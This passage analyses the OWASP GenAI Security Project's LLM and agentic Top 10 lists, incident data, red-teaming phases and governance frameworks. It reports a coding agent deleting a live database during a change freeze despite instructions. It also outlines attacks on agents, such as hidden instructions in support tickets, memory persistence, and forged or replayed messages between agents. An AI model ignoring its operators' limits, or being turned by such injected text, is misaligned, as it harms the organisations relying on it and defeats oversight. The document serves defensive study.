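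Other collections use different criteria for what to include. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (emmanuelgjr, 2026), a public dataset mapped to the 2025 list, includes real attacks, disclosed flaws and researchers' demonstrations, as well as an entry for each kind of attack in an automated testing tool. It leaves out cases of bias or unfairness unless they also involve a security problem such as a data leak or a compromised account. To find out which risks cause the most harm, a researcher would first have to separate the real attacks from the rest, which the dataset's category labels make possible.

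Counting incidents also ignores their size. A false bug report that wastes three hours of an engineer's time and a leak of a million customer records both count as one. Mend.io says that the most expensive failures are the ones without an attacker, but a count of incidents can't show that. The count supports the narrower claim that misinformation causes recorded harm more often than the voters expected, so a small rise was sensible. Misinformation rose two places from the 2025 list, but opinions may have changed since then. Comparing the final list with the 2026 vote alone would show how the incidents affected the ranking.

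### Where the votes and incidents agree

The ranking is better supported where both kinds of evidence agree. They seem to agree most closely on sensitive information disclosure, because Citadelo reports that OWASP is most confident about that risk. Bargury's claim, repeated by Invicti, that they agree most clearly on excessive agency is only partly right, though the incidents do support a high rank for it.

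Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could leave companies less secure. This is a fair warning about careless restrictions but a less convincing argument about the ranking, because OWASP defines the risk as power beyond what the task requires. For example, a system that repairs code needs permission to change that code, but not access to payroll.

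Agreement between the practitioners' vote and the incident databases is weaker evidence if both draw on the same source. Practitioners read about the same public incidents that later enter the databases, so a well-publicised leak could raise the rank of sensitive information disclosure in both. Past rankings may also influence the vote, since many voters will have learned the subject from earlier editions that put prompt injection first.

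### Ranking causes against consequences

The list also ranks different kinds of things against each other. Prompt injection is a way into an application, while sensitive information disclosure is a harm that may result. Much of the danger of prompt injection lies in harms like this, so it is hard to rank the two as separate risks.

This affects the count as well as the vote. Suppose a record contains 100 incidents. In 30 of them an injection caused a leak, in 20 a leak had some other cause, and the remaining 50 involved neither. The totals would depend entirely on the rule for sorting them:

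| Rule | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| File each incident by its cause | 30 | 20 |
| File each incident by its consequence | 0 | 50 |
| Allow several labels | 30 | 50 |

If OWASP's classifiers labeled incidents mostly by their consequences, prompt injection would have a low count regardless of how well companies defended against it. The emmanuelgjr dataset avoids forcing a choice by allowing several labels for each incident. Its label totals therefore add up to more than the number of incidents, so they can't be read as shares of the whole.

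Some entries overlap, so the ranks depend on where OWASP draws the boundaries between them. Before reading the 2026 list, Eric wrote down the three risks he thought most important. One of them, revealing too much information, covered two entries, sensitive information disclosure and hidden context exposure. If OWASP merged those two, the combined entry would have at least as many incidents as either has now, and if it split prompt injection into direct and indirect forms, each form would have fewer than prompt injection has now. rharang complained about overlapping entries in the 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories.

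OWASP's best reply is its ring diagram, which explicitly separates causes from consequences. The diagram clears up much of the confusion about how the risks relate to each other, but it doesn't show how to compare an entry point with an impact on a single scale from one to ten.

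## What else does the project publish, and who uses its work?

The project published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. The LLM list had dealt with agents mainly under excessive agency, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project needed to go deeper. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 contributors. A review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute assessed the list.

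The definitions below condense those in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). The last column is a rough comparison, not OWASP's official mapping.

| Identifier | Risk | What goes wrong | Nearest LLM risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | Prompt injection |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool unsafely while staying within its permissions | Excessive agency |
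| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials or authority that an agent holds or inherits | Excessive agency |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, plug-in, model or update is malicious or altered | Supply chain |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to | Improper output handling |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted memory or documents affect later tasks | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
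| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on the agent's wrong or deceptive output and takes a harmful action | Misinformation |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | Excessive agency, in part |

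According to Cyber Security News, OWASP separates the two lists by whether the model is a component or an actor. A shop's chatbot that only answers questions about returns is a component. If the shop lets it issue refunds and remember customers between conversations, it is an actor, and OWASP tells the developers to use both lists. The lists overlap, because excessive agency, an entry on the older list, already covers tools and permissions. The agentic list can't replace the older one, because a refund agent can still leak data or run up a bill.

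A team doesn't have to give all ten entries equal attention. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides for a January 2026 talk, matches them to kinds of agent. For an assistant that a vendor supplies and controls, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, it highlights goal hijack, memory poisoning and misplaced human trust. For a group of agents that a company runs internally, it puts communication and cascading failures first.

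The list's leaders say that these are "not theoretical risks", but in their announcement they name a real case for only six of the ten, and none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust. Some of the cases they name are demonstrations. They cite EchoLeak, the Copilot exploit, for goal hijack, but Kumar and colleagues classify it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

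### An attack on messages between agents

Insecure inter-agent communication is the clearest example of a risk that the LLM list misses. Suppose a company pays its suppliers through three agents. One approves invoices, one looks up bank details and one sends the money. Someone who gains access to the channel between them could attack in several ways:

- **Impersonation:** The attacker registers a fake bank-details agent by copying the real one's description. The other agents accept it, and it gives them the attacker's account number.
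- **Alteration:** The attacker changes the account number in a genuine message.
- **Replay:** The attacker copies a genuine order to pay £8,000 and sends it again, so the company pays twice.

None of these attacks requires tricking a model into following hidden instructions. The payment agent receives an order in the normal form, and it needs the power to pay suppliers, so it doesn't have excessive agency either.

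Sotiropoulos recommends that agents sign their messages and authenticate each other. A digital signature lets the payment agent detect whether anyone has altered an order. It also lets the agent detect impersonation if the agents have a trustworthy record of which signature belongs to whom. Signatures don't stop replay, because the copied order still carries a valid one. To prevent replay, each order needs a unique number that the payment agent will accept only once.

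Signatures also fail if an injection in an invoice tricks the real approval agent into signing a harmful order. The company therefore needs to check the content too, for example by requiring a person to confirm any new bank account.

A bad message can also set off a cascading failure. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack. Other agents trust the alert and start isolating networks and shutting down services, so the company causes its own outage. SC Media reports that OWASP also warns of feedback loops, in which agents keep repeating an unsafe action. Rate limits and barriers between groups of agents slow the spread and give staff time to step in.

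### Red teaming

In its first guide to red teaming generative AI, published in January 2025, OWASP tells teams to test the model, the safeguards around it, the wider system it runs in, and how people and other software interact with its output. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because even a model that is resistant to attack may cause harm if staff approve whatever it suggests.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, organises the work into eight phases. For a support assistant that reads customers' tickets and keeps notes, a test might go as follows:

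1. Planning: the company and the testers agree which systems and accounts the testers may attack, and when they must stop.
2. Reconnaissance: the testers find out which model, tools and data the assistant uses.
3. Attack surface mapping: they list every place where outside text can reach the assistant and every action it can take.
4. Exploitation: they file tickets containing hidden instructions and try to extract the record of an invented customer.
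5. Persistence: they check whether an instruction survives in the assistant's notes and affects the next conversation.
6. Impact assessment: they work out what a real attacker could have stolen or changed.
7. Reporting: they record the exact inputs, settings and results.
8. Remediation: the company fixes the flaws, and the testers try the same attacks again.

OWASP emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. These are harder to achieve with LLMs than with most software, because the same input can produce a different answer each time. Recording how often an attack works is therefore more useful than reporting only that it "worked". If it worked in 14 of 50 attempts before a fix and in one of 50 afterwards, the company can see both the improvement and the remaining risk.

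A red team that only simulates attackers will miss some failures. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems. No attacker triggered the failure in 92 of these events, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a public set of tests for agents, involve an attacker. Like other public records, the collection can't show how common each kind of failure is, but it does show that a team should include ordinary requests in its tests. The new manual covers safety and robustness as well as security, so these tests fall within its scope.

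People who want to practise can attack FinBot, an application that OWASP provides for learning to test agents in a controlled environment.

### Governance and control

The project's cybersecurity and governance checklist, from early 2024, is for executives and lawyers as well as security staff. An organisation following it lists the AI tools it already uses and who owns them, decides who is accountable for them, trains its staff, reviews its legal duties, and plans how to test a system before and after release. The checklist is a sensible start, but it is too general to determine how closely a company should supervise a particular agent.

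The maturity framework of June 2026 addresses that question. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) explains, an organisation rates each agent on one scale and its own governance on another. The first has six levels. It starts with tools that staff use without approval and rises through vendors' assistants and no-code agents to agents that run code and agents the company built itself. The second has four:

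| Level | Governance |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation has no policies for agents and keeps few logs. |
| 1 | It runs pilot projects without defined limits on what agents may do. |
| 2 | It has formal policies and a named owner, and people must approve high-impact decisions. |
| 3 | It monitors agents continuously, can pause them, and has software enforce its policies. |

If governance falls short of what the agent requires, the organisation can add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy. For example, a company at level 1 that has given its programmers an agent that writes and runs code could appoint an owner, keep proper logs and require approval for risky commands. If that would take months, the company could let the agent write code but not run it in the meantime.

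Unapproved tools are harder to deal with, because a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project's work on agents, told the audience at the launch to start by finding the most advanced agents in use.

The framework appears in a longer report on agent governance. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) notes that the 2025 version listed plausible threats, while the new one draws on published vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings and reports of breaches. As an example of such an incident, the article cites a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach models. It was available for three hours in March 2026, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in that period.

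The more technical *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which joined the project in 2026, calls for companies that make agent platforms to build in "hooks", points where other software can inspect what an agent is about to do and block it. A customer could then write a policy once, such as a ban on refunds over £100 without approval, and enforce it on every platform that follows the standard. This would put OWASP's advice on containment into practice. But the standard only works if platform makers adopt it, and a hook can't block an action that bypasses it.

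All this guidance takes time to read. OWASP's *Resources Library* lists 20 documents and tools released over about a year, starting with the agentic list. One set of data security guides will have twelve parts. Sotiropoulos acknowledged at the June launch that repeatedly giving people new material imposes a "cognitive tax".

### Attention is not the same as use

OWASP reported that people downloaded the 2026 LLM list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and that the project had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn. In March, OWASP had put the project's membership at more than 25,000. These figures show that many people have heard of the project, but not how many changed anything in their software, since joining a LinkedIn group takes one click and some downloads may never have been opened.

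The best evidence of use comes from outside organisations that have built on the lists. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, cites six of the ten agentic entries in its AI governance framework, according to its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. LatticeFlow AI, a testing company, turns the ten entries into 41 controls and links them to specific evaluations in its *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*.

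Researchers use the agentic list to classify reported failures. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one of its codes to each of the 451 events in their collection that fell within its scope. This suggests the categories are broad enough to describe most reported failures, although the researchers wrote rules specifically to fit events into them. They assigned more than one code to 350 of the events, so the agentic list has the same problem of overlapping categories as the LLM list.

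Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and NVIDIA cite the project's earlier guidance on threats to agents, and that GoDaddy runs a naming service for agents based on one of its proposals. GoDaddy's use is the most substantial, because a company can cite a document without following it. All three examples concern the project's work on agents, so they don't show that anyone uses the Top 10.

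The project has also mapped its risks to other organisations' frameworks. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list links each risk to guidance from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act. This could save a lot of work for a company that already has to meet an ISO standard, because it can look up which of its existing controls help against prompt injection and where it has gaps.

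But OWASP made these links, so they don't show that NIST, ISO or the EU has adopted the lists. Similarly, OWASP consulted the Cloud Security Alliance on the agentic list and mapped the LLM risks to the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, but neither step shows that the Alliance tells its members to follow OWASP.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the LLM list in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. This is weak evidence too, because OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* carries a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the catalogue's tools, and nobody had submitted an example of the list in use.

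Governments have had some contact with the project. Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI, sat on the agentic list's review board and praised the list. Sotiropoulos names Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its financial regulator among the organisations consulted. He also wrote the guide to implementing the British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity. That guide is now part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. However, no regulator appears to require companies to follow either list.

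The OWASP AI Exchange, which has a 384-page guide to AI security, is a separate OWASP project, though its work is easily mistaken for the GenAI Security Project's. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange*, the guide shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. If this account, which is the AI Exchange's own, is accurate, the guide has influenced formal standards more directly than anything the GenAI Security Project can show.

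### Are organisations that follow the guidance more secure?

No published study appears to have compared organisations that follow the project's guidance with similar ones that don't. The nearest substitute is a comparison of documents in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), which scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic guidance scored highest overall, at 65.3%.

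OWASP's 65.3% is probably an average score of 1.96 out of 3, on a scale that gives a framework one point even for a threat it doesn't address. If so, a framework with nothing relevant in it would still score 33%. The figure is unlikely to be the share of threats that OWASP covers. The researchers also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, so none could cover 65.3% of them overall.

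The list of threats is also open to question. A generative AI model generated about 1,700 candidates, and one certified practitioner did the first review. Even a perfect score would show only that OWASP had written about every threat, not that its remedies work.

Incident records don't show whether OWASP's advice works either. Kumar and colleagues did not analyze how well controls worked because public reports gave too little information about it. A simple survey would also mislead. Companies that follow the advice probably spend more on security in general, which would make the advice look better than it is. They may also notice more of their own incidents, which would make it look worse. A large company could run a fairer test by introducing the guidance in some randomly chosen teams before others, then having the same red team attack both groups' applications.

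### Why the lists have no pass mark

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both lists with turning scattered research into accessible categories that teams can test. It also criticises them for lacking detail about how attacks appear in practice and for being hard to translate into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the criticism is fair, because a developer can't tell from the words "excessive agency" whether an application passes.

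According to Infosecurity Magazine, the lists are meant to help developers and security staff improve their strategies and set priorities. OWASP (2025) calls the agentic list a "clear starting point", and it doesn't present the lists as tests. A universal pass mark would be hard to write because the right limits depend on the task. But a company whose agent only summarises files can write its own requirement, such as that the agent's account must be unable to delete anything, and test it by trying to delete a file from that account.

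However, the project has made this defence harder to sustain. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the agentic list a "benchmark" in the title of their announcement and promise "recognition, certification" to organisations that put it into practice through an Adoption Challenge. To certify anyone credibly, the project would have to publish requirements that an organisation could fail to meet.
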